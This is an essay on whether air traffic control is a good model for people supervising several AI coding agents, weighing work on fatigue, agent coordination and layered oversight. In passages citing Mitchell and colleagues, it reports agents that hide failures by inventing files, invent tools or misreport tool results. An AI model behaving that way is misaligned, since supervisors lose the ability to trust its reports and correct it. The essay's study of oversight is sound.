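# Where the air traffic control analogy fails for supervising fleets of AI agents

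## What a controller does and what a supervisor of AI agents does

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft from colliding and keep traffic moving in an orderly way. They work in airport towers or radar rooms and direct pilots by radio. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a task over many steps, with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Some software developers now supervise several agents at once. They write little code by hand and spend their time assigning tasks, answering questions and checking results. A fleet is a group of agents working under one supervisor or team.

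The two jobs are superficially similar. In each, one person directs many aircraft or agents by sending them messages, without operating them directly. The analogy treats the supervisor as the controller and the agents as the aircraft.

A separate debate, which uses much the same vocabulary, concerns AI systems that would do the controller's own job. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, trains AI agents to direct aircraft in a simulated copy of UK airspace and tests them against a framework modelled on the basic course for trainee controllers. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence the project needs before anyone can trust the copy. In Freethink's *Aerospace engineer explains why AI can't replace air traffic controllers*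 (about 2023), an engineer who led a National Academies study of controller staffing argues that people will stay central because they contribute most when something happens that no designer planned for. That debate is about whether a human or an AI should direct pilots. The comparison with agent supervision keeps a human in charge but replaces piloted aircraft with AI agents, so evidence on one question does little to settle the other.

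### One flight through a sector

Controllers divide the sky into sectors, which are three-dimensional blocks of airspace with fixed boundaries. A sector near a busy airport may cover a few cubic miles, and a quiet one at high altitude more than 30,000, according to an engineer in Freethink. In the UK, one tactical controller is normally responsible for a sector at any time, according to a 2026 article in Stuff by a researcher who has observed and interviewed British controllers. In the United States, under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Team Position Responsibilities*, the whole sector team shares responsibility, whether one, two or three people are on duty. When traffic builds up, a second or third controller joins in, or the team splits the sector in two.

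Before an airliner crosses from one sector into the next, its controller must hand it over to the next sector's controller. The FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification* sets out what each controller does. The receiving controller checks that the target's position on the display matches its attached data, issues any restrictions the aircraft must meet to enter safely, and only then accepts it. The controller handing it over passes on whatever the display does not show, such as an assigned heading, a speed restriction or a drift from the cleared route, and must resolve any conflict with other traffic in the old sector before telling the pilot to change radio frequency. Once the handover has begun, the old controller needs the new one's approval to change the aircraft's path, altitude or speed, unless the two have agreed otherwise, so both know throughout who may do what with the aircraft.

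The pilot calls in on the new frequency, and the new controller issues a clearance, which authorises the aircraft to proceed under stated conditions, such as descending to 33,000 feet and staying there. The purpose of a clearance, according to the FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2015), is to prevent collisions between known aircraft, meaning those the controller knows about. It does not permit a pilot to break a rule or fly unsafely.

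The pilot repeats the clearance aloud, and the FAA's *Radio and Interphone Communications* makes the controller responsible for checking that this readback is correct. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, written by a controller, describes what happens when that check fails. The controller clears a pilot down to 4,000 feet, the pilot reads back 3,000, and the controller misses the error. The pilot, now sure of the wrong number, descends into another aircraft's altitude. According to the article, the rules make this the controller's mistake.

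Pilots also check controllers. Each aircraft has a pilot in command, who is directly responsible for it, has final authority over its safe operation, and may depart from the flight rules in an emergency that demands immediate action. Under the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities*, a pilot questions any heading or altitude that seems wrong and asks for a new clearance if the first seems unsafe. Controllers do not assign a speed to an aircraft at or above 39,000 feet without the pilot's consent. The FAA deliberately makes pilots' and controllers' duties overlap so that one can compensate when the other fails.

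Between messages the controller watches the display and compares it with the flight data. Separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts come before every other service. The job centres on the separation minimum, the smallest distance the rules permit between two aircraft. In the FAA's *Radar Separation* it is 5 nautical miles for en route traffic below 60,000 feet, and 3 miles in certain areas with good radar coverage. The usual vertical minimum is 1,000 feet, according to the magazine Flying. Two aircraft need to meet only one of these minimums. They can be two miles apart if one is 1,000 feet lower, but if they are four miles apart at the same altitude, in airspace with the 5-mile minimum, they have lost separation.

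Suppose a second airliner is on a crossing course, and the two will pass within three miles of each other at 33,000 feet in several minutes. The controller has a short list of remedies: a new heading, altitude or speed for either aircraft. The controller picks one, perhaps a turn that takes the first aircraft behind the second, listens to the pilot's readback, and watches the display to confirm the turn.

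If the controller misses a conflict, there are still safety nets, which are automatic warnings that work independently of the controller's plan. Ground systems give a controller up to two minutes' notice, and equipment on board gives pilots up to 40 seconds, according to SKYbrary's *Safety Nets*. Two airliners approaching head-on at 480 knots each are about 32 nautical miles apart two minutes before they meet. Controllers had to learn how far to trust these alerts. One of the British controllers quoted in Stuff remembered that colleagues were nervous when the conflict alert was introduced, then grew more confident as they learned the small minority of situations in which it was wrong.

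Handover out is the same process as handover in, from the sending controller's side. If the two controllers have not coordinated, each must keep aircraft at least 2.5 miles inside the shared boundary in en route airspace below 60,000 feet, so that aircraft on either side stay at least the required 5 miles apart.

*Flight to the Future* (1997), a US National Research Council study of the human side of air traffic control, describes peaks and troughs in controllers' workload, with errors in light and moderate traffic as well as heavy. When traffic surges, controllers spend less time on each aircraft, drop minor tasks, ask a colleague to take over some of the work, stack aircraft in holding patterns or keep them out of the sector.

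### One supervisor and three coding agents

No rulebook defines the supervisor's job, so the best description comes from asking people who do it. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers from their own research organisation at Microsoft and invited them to walk through real projects on a shared screen. Half were doctoral interns, and all had run parallel sessions at least ten times. The interviews therefore describe practised enthusiasts, and newcomers may fare worse. The developers most commonly ran three agents at once.

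Long and colleagues show the work in sequence through an invented developer, Amelia. She uses ParallelPilot, a planning tool and dashboard they built, which raised output on short tasks in their own trial. Her day goes more smoothly than a real one because the dashboard shows her things that the interviewed developers had to notice for themselves.

Amelia has five tickets, each a written request for one change. Three are for a support website: fix how it splits lists into pages, add a spreadsheet export, and improve what users see when a list is empty. The other two are for a separate data import program: make it retry failed imports, then write tests for the retries. Before she starts an agent, she has to know which tickets can run side by side. The page fix and the export change the same file, so she schedules them one after the other. The tests depend on decisions made while writing the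 retry feature, so they have to wait for it. That leaves three tickets that can start at once, one for each of three agents. She declines the fourth agent the planning tool offers, because the other two tickets would still have to wait.

The supervisor then has to instruct each agent. The interviewed developers gave their agents background notes, relevant files, constraints and a definition of success, and nine of the 14 had built reusable instructions to save effort. Most also divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. Some used separate working copies of the same code.

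About a minute after the launch, as Amelia is getting up for a break, the agent working on the import program sends her a question about whether the program should abandon the whole import or skip the one bad record when every retry has failed. She answers in that agent's window and work resumes. Later she gets another question, about whether the program should report success or failure when it exits after skipping records. Both answers depend on what the program's users want from it, which Amelia has to know or find out.

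Amelia sees the first question because a card on her dashboard turns yellow and blinks, but the interviewed developers mostly relied on noticing that a spinner had stopped. They arranged windows across their screens, glanced between them, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting on a question they had missed. Long and colleagues identify four signals that bring a supervisor back to an agent: it has finished, it needs clarification, it has hit an error, or it is taking suspiciously long, as when a deployment that should take two or three minutes is still running after ten. Developers most often missed the questions and the errors, the two that needed an immediate response. One participant returned to a window and could neither remember nor find what they had told the agent to do.

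A supervisor also reviews the agents' work. Amelia inspects the finished empty-list page and confirms it. When the page fix is done, she checks that too and starts the export. It is less clear how closely real supervisors look. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person who concentrates reads 20 to 40. One participant kept up with sessions through written summaries and said, "I'm not looking at code."

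The last step is merging, or combining the separate changes into one working program. If two agents have edited the same lines, someone must decide which version to keep. One developer accepted such overlaps and resolved them at the end. Another found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

Long and colleagues sum up these practices as planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging, which they deliberately abbreviate to PILOT. They compare the developer to an airline pilot, who relies on instruments because no one can keep track of everything unaided. The air traffic control comparison makes the same developer a controller on the ground. Both comparisons are easy to recognise, so ease of recognition is no guide to which profession's habits to borrow.

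### What an argument from analogy needs

A practice that works for air traffic controllers transfers to supervisors of AI agents only if the feature of air traffic that makes it effective, or something that does the same job, is also present in supervising agents. The practical argument for borrowing a practice is that it works for controllers and that supervising agents is like controlling traffic. Resemblances other than that feature, however many, do not support the argument.

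The FAA requires pilots to see and avoid other traffic when the weather permits. When a flight passes from clear air into cloud, nearly everything stays the same, including the aircraft, the crew, the sector and the controller, but see-and-avoid stops working because the pilots can no longer see other traffic.

The test also shows which differences can be ignored. Agents lack the weight and wings of aircraft, but a readback doesn't depend on either, so this difference is no reason to avoid asking agents for readbacks. A readback catches mistakes because the pilot repeats what they understood, and a controller listening for a wrong altitude can easily notice it.

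Rulebooks mostly list duties without explaining them, but the FAA says that the duties of pilots and controllers overlap to provide redundancy. This kind of redundancy needs two parties who can each notice the other's errors. If a pilot carried out every instruction without question, the duties would still overlap on paper but would no longer provide that protection.

Four features of air traffic matter most in the dispute over fleets of agents. One is that each aircraft has a responsible pilot, so a controller can issue a short instruction and rely on someone competent to fly the aircraft and to refuse a bad instruction. Another is that the tasks are similar. Some flights need special handling, as in Freethink's story of a tower controller who has a pilot fly past so that the controller can look at the landing gear. But most flights through a sector need the same few things from the controller,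 and the same few remedies work for nearly all of them.

Air traffic also has a measurable safety criterion, a separation of five miles or 1,000 feet between aircraft. A computer can check this from radar data without information about the purpose of either flight, which makes conflict alerts possible. The fourth feature is bounded space. A sector has an edge, so a controller can know which aircraft are inside it, hand one over at a definite line, keep a buffer along that line and, if necessary, refuse to let another one in.

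## The case for treating agent supervision like air traffic control

People recommend air traffic control as a model for supervising AI agents for different reasons. Some argue that supervisors, whose attention is as limited as controllers', should get the same protections. Others point out that agents overwrite one another's work unless something puts their actions in order. A third argument is based on the organisation around the controller, in which other people study errors over months and check that everyone follows the rules. A company could give its supervisors rest breaks without buying software to sequence its agents, so an objection to one of these arguments may not apply to the others.

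### The same limits on attention

The most detailed proposal is Stephan Schwab's *You Trust Your Life to People You Quietly Look Down On* (2026), an article for managers of software developers. He argues that aviation authorities limit controllers' hours and require rest because tired controllers made fatal mistakes. The rules vary by country, but no authority assumes that a controller can stay fully alert all day. A developer who checks the work of several agents tires in the same way but usually has no such protection.

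Schwab argues that reviewing agents' code is demanding, though he expects managers to call it light work because it is done at a desk. He says a senior engineer has to keep a whole system in mind while agents produce changes at superhuman speed, and that the dangerous error may be one that corrupts data and stays hidden for nine months. He compares a developer who looks idle while three agents run to a controller watching three radar screens. He has worked this way himself and describes a tight chest, unrefreshing sleep and the exhaustion of being constantly on call.

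His remedy is a daily window of about two hours in which two people review high-risk agent output together, without interruption and within one domain, meaning one part of the business or its software. They check whether a change makes sense as a design as well as whether it passes its tests. They finish by writing handoff notes that list unresolved risks, their assumptions and the conditions for undoing a change, and they rotate out on time even if they feel productive. High-risk work then waits for the next window, while low-risk work continues.

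Schwab also lists what a manager should measure, including how many defects get past review, how much work needs redoing within seven days and what share of approved changes the supervisors can explain clearly. If those figures worsen while output rises, he would conclude that the team is making future incidents more likely.

He reports no trial of this schedule, and the two hours are his own judgment. He borrows as much from the cockpit, where two pilots check each other, as from the control room. His schedule is easier to adopt than a controller's because a finished code change can wait until morning, whereas aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so somebody has to cover a busy sector all the time. That advantage disappears when agents act on live systems without submitting changes for approval.

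Better tools may not raise the limit on how much one person can supervise. *mental capacity is a bottleneck*, a post on the blog of the software firm madewithlove, illustrates this with a thought experiment. A controller who handles 20 aircraft gets an AI assistant that predicts flight paths, suggests routes, warns of collisions and handles messages. The controller takes on 50 aircraft, then 100, then 200, and the dashboards look healthy throughout. At 20, the controller knew where each aircraft was going and the reason for each decision, but at 200 the controller understands only fragments and has no independent way to judge which tool is right when one suggests a route and another flags a conflict.

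The post then describes a company where one agent restructures a core module while another adds a feature that relies on the module's old behaviour. Each change is correct on its own, and only one employee knows the whole system well enough to see that they conflict. The aircraft numbers are invented, so the story illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it.

Supervisors may also fail to notice when they have passed their limit. TinyFish's *the foreman problem*, an article in a vendor's newsletter, cites a study by the research organisation METR in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, while measurements showed they were 19% slower. The developers were working on code they knew well, which is a different job from supervising a fleet. Still, a gap that large is a reason to rotate supervisors on a schedule rather than waiting until they feel tired. TinyFish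 also reports that experienced controllers told researchers they could manage two to five autonomous drones.

Researchers who do not take air traffic control as their model have proposed similar remedies. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practised its operator is when they have to step in. Agents also ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them to sustain their attention, and preserve their skill in the underlying work. They also want developers to add deliberate friction that makes users stop and think.

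They ask for more than Schwab does, because a well-rested supervisor who no longer writes any code could still lose the ability to judge it, and no shift limit would prevent that. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and some self-reports from developers, so it makes the decline plausible but doesn't show how fast it happens in people who supervise fleets.

The display could also protect the supervisor's attention. In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, an article from the Swedish research institute RISE, Sverker Janson, who directs its applied AI centre, mentions having seven agent terminals open. His colleague Laurynas Adomaitis replies that this works but is a very poor interface, since it does not show how far each agent has got or how the agents relate to one another. The institute's researchers propose a control room for agents, though they model it on real-time strategy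 games, in which a player commands many units in groups and zooms in where something needs attention.

In a follow-up piece, Adomaitis argues that being in control cannot mean checking every step, and that a person needs signals good enough to act on. In an experiment he describes, several agents spent two weeks building a large software product. They fell into loops when every intermediate result had to be perfect, and moved forward only once they could submit nearly correct code and repair it later. He gives no figures for the errors that remained, so the experiment is better evidence that checking everything can stall agents than that checking less is safe.

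These proposals depend on the fact that people's attention is limited and wears out, whatever the agents are like. Supervisors would work in shorter periods, on fewer things at once, with a colleague or a better display. The proposals don't establish how many agents are too many, or whether controllers' particular rules on rest and handover would help.

### Agents that collide

Companies that sell software for running many agents make a different comparison, in which the controller is a program. Airia's *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Need a Traffic Controller* (2026) opens with an airport that has no controllers, where every pilot is competent but they take off when they feel ready and claim runways on a first-come basis. Airia expects many businesses to be in this position soon, with dozens of agents built separately by different teams and all using the same systems.

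The article compares a mid-air collision to two agents updating the same customer record, where one overwrites the other's changes and neither detects a problem. In another example, a sales agent marks a customer as a priority while a risk agent flags the same customer for review. In a third, an operations agent updates a system, a monitoring agent treats the update as a fault, a repair agent reverses it, and the operations agent tries again, so the cycle repeats indefinitely.

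Airia proposes an orchestration platform, a program that coordinates the agents. It tracks which agents are active and what they are using, sends each task to a suitable agent, and locks records so that only one agent can change a record at a time. It also applies rules about which agent's output takes precedence, and it can pause an agent, undo its actions or shut it down. It passes conflicts that the rules cannot settle to human decision-makers. Airia sells such a platform, and its article ends by offering a demonstration and contains no measurements.

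Other sellers use the analogy more loosely. ServiceNow's *Why the DOW’s 100,000 agents need an AI Control Tower* is a sponsored page aimed at the US Department of War, whose staff have created more than 100,000 agents on an internal service. The page raises questions about which AI is running, who owns it and whether it complies with the rules, so its "tower" is more like an aircraft register than a controller keeping planes apart. AgilePoint (2026) announced an "Agentic Operations Control Tower" that coordinates agents, business software and human approvals in work such as settling billing disputes, with each step assigned to an agent, a program or a person.

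According to Snowflake's *The Agentic Control Plane*, the similar phrase "control plane" comes from system architecture, where it means the layer that configures and governs work while another layer carries it out. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* describes a layer that routes requests, enforces permissions and applies policies before an agent's action runs. In June, IBM began selling one with a dashboard that ranks alerts by priority (IBM, 2026). These products do some of the things Airia wants from a traffic controller, but "plane" here does not refer to aircraft, so the name is no evidence that their makers had aviation in mind.

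Sellers also disagree about whether there should be a central controller. In Fierce Network's *Q&A*, an interviewer asked Joe Cumello of the software vendor Blue Planet for the equivalent of air traffic control for agents. He described a network of agents that work under shared rules and context, and rejected the idea of one central AI managing each of them. He worries that thousands of agents could have legitimate but incompatible goals.

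Researchers with no platform to sell offer better evidence that agents collide. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of multi-agent systems are concurrency problems, which database engineers have studied for decades. In one example, an agent reads a shared file and starts writing code that calls a function in it, while another agent renames the function. Both do their tasks correctly, but the program breaks. In another, two agents edit different parts of the same version of a file, and whichever saves last erases the other's work.

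Ordinary programs have these problems too, but agents are more exposed to them because a language model may reason for seconds or minutes between reading a file and changing it. Saving a file takes milliseconds, so other agents can alter it several times in that interval.

Yang and colleagues collect results from several systems. In one, coding agents that worked in separate copies of the code, with a check when the copies were merged, scored 63.3%. Agents without that isolation scored 55.5%, slightly below the 57.2% of a single agent. In another system, the share of problems solved fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers removed the chart of task dependencies. Amelia, the invented developer, worked out those dependencies by hand when she scheduled her tickets.

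The paper's estimate of how common such failures are is less well supported. It attributes "inter-agent misalignment", which accounts for 36.9% of failures in one dataset, to outdated reads and inconsistent data. But Mitchell and colleagues use the same term for an agent that fails to pass on information or ask for it, which locking a file would not fix.

Yang and colleagues discuss four remedies: isolation, locking, ordering and checking for conflicts before changes take effect. Locks are a particular problem for agents, because one agent may wait minutes while another reasons, and cancelling a conflicting task throws away expensive reasoning. *CoAgent* (2026) presents a protocol that repairs the affected work instead, without a person directing the agents, so that the final result matches what they would have produced by working one at a time.

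The coordination argument depends on agents sharing a space where one can unknowingly spoil another's work. Like pilots in cloud, they need someone who can see what they cannot. The supervisor's job is to plan tasks so that they do not overlap, decide in advance which agent takes precedence, and settle the conflicts that software passes on. Yang and colleagues expect less risk of this kind when agents work on separate material, and a traffic controller would have little to do there. Their evidence supports sequencing agents' actions, but the techniques come from databases, so it gives little reason to copy aviation's methods.

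### The organisation behind the controller

The third argument is that supervisors of agents, like air traffic controllers, need to work inside an organisation that also watches for errors. The best source for this argument is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI that twenty researchers developed from a 2025 seminar. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce an AI system's risks, in which people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. To intervene, a person needs the authority and skill to act, and an action they can take in time.

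The framework has at least three layers. People in the real-time layer watch individual outputs and can halt, change or override one before it does harm. People in the systemic layer look at patterns over days or weeks and retrain the AI system or redesign the work around it. People in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. One person may work in several layers, and people in one layer can pass on problems that only those in another can fix.

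Gaube and colleagues discuss air traffic control as one of four cases, along with hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast aircraft paths, warn of collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. The controller may accept a recommendation, modify it, override it or check it with a pilot, and can switch off a tool that malfunctions. A manager in the control room monitors workload across sectors and decides when to split or merge them.

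Experienced controllers, safety engineers and AI developers support the controllers on duty by studying logs and replaying incidents to find out why a prediction was wrong. Software changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. Compliance staff, whose roles are separate from operations, can demand evidence and suspend a system or a person. Incident reports go up through these layers, and new procedures come back down to the controllers.

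According to the paper, "Infeasible oversight is almost unheard of" in air traffic control. The paper gives no figures for this, and it notes that overseeing controllers is harder when the main systems are unusable and many organisations rely on a basic backup with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. It also describes conditions that could explain the good record, such as logs of every action a controller takes and the power to split a sector before its traffic overwhelms anyone. On that reading, oversight is feasible because organisations keep the work within what people can oversee.

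The AI in this case advises the controller rather than being controlled, so the case is evidence about people who review a recommendation before acting on it. Applying this evidence to agents that act on their own goes beyond what Gaube and colleagues studied.

Suppose an agent that imports customer data starts skipping records it cannot read. The supervisor notices one bad import and stops it, which is real-time oversight. A colleague who reads a month of logs finds that agents on several projects skip records in the same way, and changes the instructions they all receive. Someone outside the team checks that the logs exist and that the company may let agents handle customer data at all. The supervisor only has to stop what looks wrong and report it to people who can change the system. Like air traffic control, this arrangement would need an organisation with the records, staff and authority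 to learn from errors, and a company can build one whether or not its agents resemble aircraft.

Adding overseers does not automatically improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would become unclear between two people assigned to oversee the AI. The reviewers in Schwab's paired window would face the same risk unless someone settled beforehand which of them decides.

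Gaube and colleagues do not offer air traffic control as a model for fleets. They warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, which may need guardrails before deployment. If so, the systemic and compliance layers would have to handle many of the tasks that a controller performs from moment to moment.

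## The case that the comparison misleads

Critics of the comparison have other models for the supervisor's job. Only one, an executive at a software company, explicitly criticizes the control tower model, and he objects that a tower is too small a part of an airport. The others write about developers and other users of agents rather than controllers, but the work they describe differs from a controller's in important ways.

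### Watching agents and governing them

In *The Control Tower Fallacy*, Cox (2026) asks readers to imagine an airport with expert controllers, excellent radar and no passenger screening. The baggage company also decides who may enter the cockpit, and the check-in staff certify aircraft as fit to fly. Air traffic is well managed, but no sensible person would board. Tristan Cox is head of AI for Asia-Pacific at Workato, which sells the kind of controls he recommends.

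Cox argues that controllers have a "carefully bounded mandate". They direct aircraft, but they don't screen passengers or check whether the caterer's staff are allowed on the airfield. Companies now use "control tower" for software that displays what agents are doing and can flag or halt one that misbehaves. Cox thinks such software is useful but doesn't establish on whose behalf an agent acts, which systems it may enter or whether a named person authorised what it did. He assigns those questions to a control plane, the governing layer that IBM and Snowflake also describe.

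Many agents work under a shared account, which Cox compares to a master key that belongs to no one. After such an agent changes a record, an investigator finds only that service account AI_AGENT_01 made a call at 14:23. Cox wants the investigator to be able to see that the agent acted for Sarah Chen, a grants officer, and to see her role, her permissions at the time and a reference number for the approval. The agent should also have only her permissions.

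Some agents run on a schedule, so nobody is instructing them when they act. Cox would trace each of their actions to the person who approved the rule behind it. If someone decided that an agent may pay any invoice under $50 without scrutiny, the record of each such payment should include that person's name. He also treats an agent's standing instructions as a policy document, which nobody should change without approval, a version history and a way to undo the change.

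Cox's best evidence comes from Australia's robodebt scheme, in which a government program calculated welfare debts automatically. He attributes the years it took to unwind partly to a lack of records linking debts to responsible officials. But robodebt did not involve AI agents, and he has no figures on whether companies that keep such records have fewer failures. He asks readers to hold Workato to the same standards as every other vendor, but he also warns them against giving this job to IT service platforms, companies that build language models or, unless they have rare expertise, the big cloud providers' own tools. Following all of that advice would leave a buyer few options besides firms like his.

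Cox's objection is strongest against dashboards that vendors market as control towers. It is weaker against the comparison between a supervisor and a controller, because controllers authorise aircraft movements as well as watching them. But their clearances cover only where the aircraft goes. Controllers rely on other people to have licensed the crew and inspected the aircraft, and they do not see that work. A company that copies only the controller's job has no one doing the equivalent checks on its agents.

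His own model also doesn't explain how anyone would notice a mistake. Suppose a fraudster sends forty invoices for $49 each. The agent pays them all, within its permissions, and the records correctly name the person who approved the $50 rule. Those records show who must answer for the loss, but not that the payments were wrong.

### Judging the work

Addy Osmani, an engineer who spent 14 years at Google and now works on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, argues in *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026) that judging the work is the scarce part. Starting another agent takes one sentence, but somebody then has to check what it produces and reconcile it with whatever the other agents changed. He calls the gap between what agents produce and what a person can properly accept the "orchestration tax".

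He compares the supervisor to a lock in the programming language Python. A Python program can have many threads, or strands of work, but traditionally only the thread holding the lock can run Python code at any moment. Agents can all write at once, but work that requires a real understanding of the system has to wait for the one person who has it.

Osmani connects this to Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job gets when several processors share it. If a fraction *s* of the job must be done one step at a time, *N* processors speed it up by at most 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*), which can never exceed 1/*s*. Suppose a task takes an hour, and 15 minutes of that is the supervisor's own judgement, so *s* is a quarter. Four agents then make the work about 2.3 times as fast, 20 agents make it about 3.5 times as fast, and the speedup stays below four times however many agents are added.

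Osmani gives no fraction of his own, and the formula is too generous because it leaves out the effort of switching between agents. Supervisors have to recall each problem when they return to it. Osmani therefore recommends running only as many agents as the supervisor can review properly, which for most people is a low single-digit number. He gives agents isolated tasks that need him only at the end. He handles odd bugs and design questions himself, one at a time, because they are mostly a matter of judgement. He also has agents prove whatever a machine can check, for example by writing a test that passes.

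Controllers have a bottleneck too, since they can speak to only one pilot at a time, but they are finished with an aircraft once it leaves their sector. Someone still has to understand an agent's work after the agent finishes, and unread work piles up. A team can split a busy sector between two controllers who both know the rules, whereas a second reviewer would first have to learn the system.

In *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), Osmani writes that someone running four agents has to keep four problems in mind and estimate how badly each might be going wrong unseen. The worry continues even when no agent needs an answer. He argues that people can supervise more agents than they can understand, and that going past the limit feels productive because they are accepting so much output. His own limit is usually three or four agents, fewer if the tasks are new to him.

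These are one developer's observations of himself. They overlap with what Schwab, who supports the comparison, says about exhaustion, and they don't show that Schwab's rest periods would fail. But they suggest that a rested supervisor would still face a queue of work that only they can judge. Osmani's employer benefits when developers run more agents, so his advice to run only a few doesn't serve its commercial interest.

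### Wanting the result and policing the agent

A pilot and an airline want their flight to reach Madrid, but the controller has no personal stake in that and can refuse them a route without giving up anything. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone who uses an agent has both roles. The user wants the agent to finish a task, and is also supposed to grant its permissions, check its accuracy, judge whether its steps are safe and foresee possible consequences.

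Suppose Amelia, the invented developer, needs her spreadsheet export by the evening, and the agent asks permission to install a package she has never heard of. If she refuses or investigates, she delays her own work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody should oversee an agent if they benefit when its output is approved. Air traffic control already separates these roles, so on this point the comparison shows that the supervisor's job lacks that separation.

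The record of what an agent did is also much harder to read than a radar display. It can include the agent's written reasoning, the tools it chose, the settings it passed to them, its changing plans and its exchanges with other components. Some of this may disappear before anyone looks at it. Mitchell and colleagues say that a simple question, such as why the agent picked a tool, can be impossible to answer in practice. So people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

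Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that supervisors will learn when to distrust agents the way the British controllers learned when to distrust their conflict alert. Earlier tools, such as search engines, gave people results to evaluate, whereas agents ask them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. A supervisor may have to start again with each new model. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which better reasoning made agents more likely to invent tools or misreport what the tools had returned.

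Mitchell and colleagues' most distinctive worry is about training. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could produce agents that write more confident and more easily skimmed summaries, which tired users would approve even faster. Controllers' methods offer no protection against this because aircraft don't change in response to a controller's inattention. The researchers call this loop potential and haven't shown it happening.

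Mitchell and colleagues would build the job around what a person can attend to, rather than model it on another profession. Users would sometimes write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers would plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer was still reading, and would order a break, a change of task or retraining for anyone who missed them. The researchers acknowledge that these tests are workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to rate staff.

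### Manager, reviewer and technical lead

In the manager model, the supervisor also decides what work to do, whereas controllers don't decide whether a flight should happen or where it should go. Osmani, in *Your AI coding agents need a manager* (2026), argues that once code is easy to produce, "should we build this?" becomes the bottleneck. His supervisor writes each agent a brief with the outcome, the constraints, what to leave alone and how to check the result. The supervisor also limits how many jobs are under way and decides in advance what would justify abandoning one. An agent that has made little progress in 15 minutes has to stop and report what is blocking it.

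Managers also look at collisions differently. When two agents edit the same file, Airia's solution is software that locks the file. Osmani treats the clash as a mistake in dividing the work, like a manager assigning five engineers to one file, and he would redefine the tasks.

But a manager relies on staff who can be held to account. A trusted employee can work unwatched because they will have to explain a bad result, may lose a promotion over it, and will remember it next time. Agents "cannot inherit the consequences" (Osmani, *Own the Outer Loop*, 2026), so a person still has to make the final decision on their work and explain it later.

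Managers also depend on what their staff tell them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or using a different source when they couldn't reach the one they needed. Employees hide failures too, but a manager can question and discipline them. A status report every 15 minutes is of little use unless someone compares it with the agent's logs.

A reviewer reads a finished change and judges whether it is good enough to accept, whereas a controller can do a perfect job without knowing what a flight is for. The review model also explains why some work deserves far more attention than other work. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Osmani gives a settings change an automatic check and a glance, while a change to payment code gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person responsible for that system. In en route airspace, controllers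 keep a nearly empty airliner the same five miles from other traffic as a full one.

Osmani says code review worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, and agents have reversed that. Reviewers could also ask the author why they had done something. An agent's reasoning usually disappears once the change is made, so the reviewer has to work out what the change was for. He quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani expects better tools to help, for example by attaching a note of what the agent tried and ruled out.

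Osmani no longer expects a person to read every line, and he cites one vendor's figures suggesting that developers already merge more changes unread. He would have people sample the work, audit the system and save careful reading for changes that could do serious damage. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Osmani and two colleagues call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong. Other agents then do much of the reading, although Anthropic's reviewing agents comment on changes and leave approval to a person, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Osmani warns that when one model writes the code, another reviews it and a third judges it, all three may miss the same things.

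Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who runs 20 to 30 agents, ships around 40 changes a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Instead, Chen writes detailed plans beforehand and has built automatic checks that run on each change before it goes in. In terms of Amdahl's law, he now makes his judgements at the start, and each one covers more work. Osmani thinks this is reasonable for someone who works alone and has no old system to maintain, but dangerous for a team with many users.

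The reviewer model also assumes that nothing happens until the reviewer agrees. An agent that can send emails or delete records may do harm before there is anything to review. The controller is a better comparison here, because a controller acts in advance to prevent a collision.

A technical lead is the senior engineer who divides a project among developers, reviews their work and fits it together. Osmani, in *The future of agentic coding* (2026), uses this role as a model for a supervisor who gives one agent the server side of a feature, another the user interface and a third the tests. These three pieces must work as one program, whereas two airliners that have passed safely have nothing more to do with each other. The technical lead can settle the shared parts first and have the agents build on them, a task that controllers don't have.

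In that January essay, Osmani says that the supervisor's effort comes mostly at the start and the end, with little in between. By April, in *Your parallel Agent limit*, he reported a continuous stream of judgement calls that could not wait the way email can. Amelia's first question arrived about a minute after she started her agents. During that middle stretch, the supervisor is more like a controller who watches throughout than a lead who waits for finished work.

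Technical leads also know the system because they have worked on it, and a lead who delegates everything may lose that knowledge. Osmani cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which engineers who wrote code with AI scored 50% on a test of how well they understood it, compared with 67% for those who wrote it themselves. The trial did not follow people who supervise fleets, so it is only weak evidence of what would happen to a lead over several years. On a human team, the junior developers would at least know how their own parts worked.

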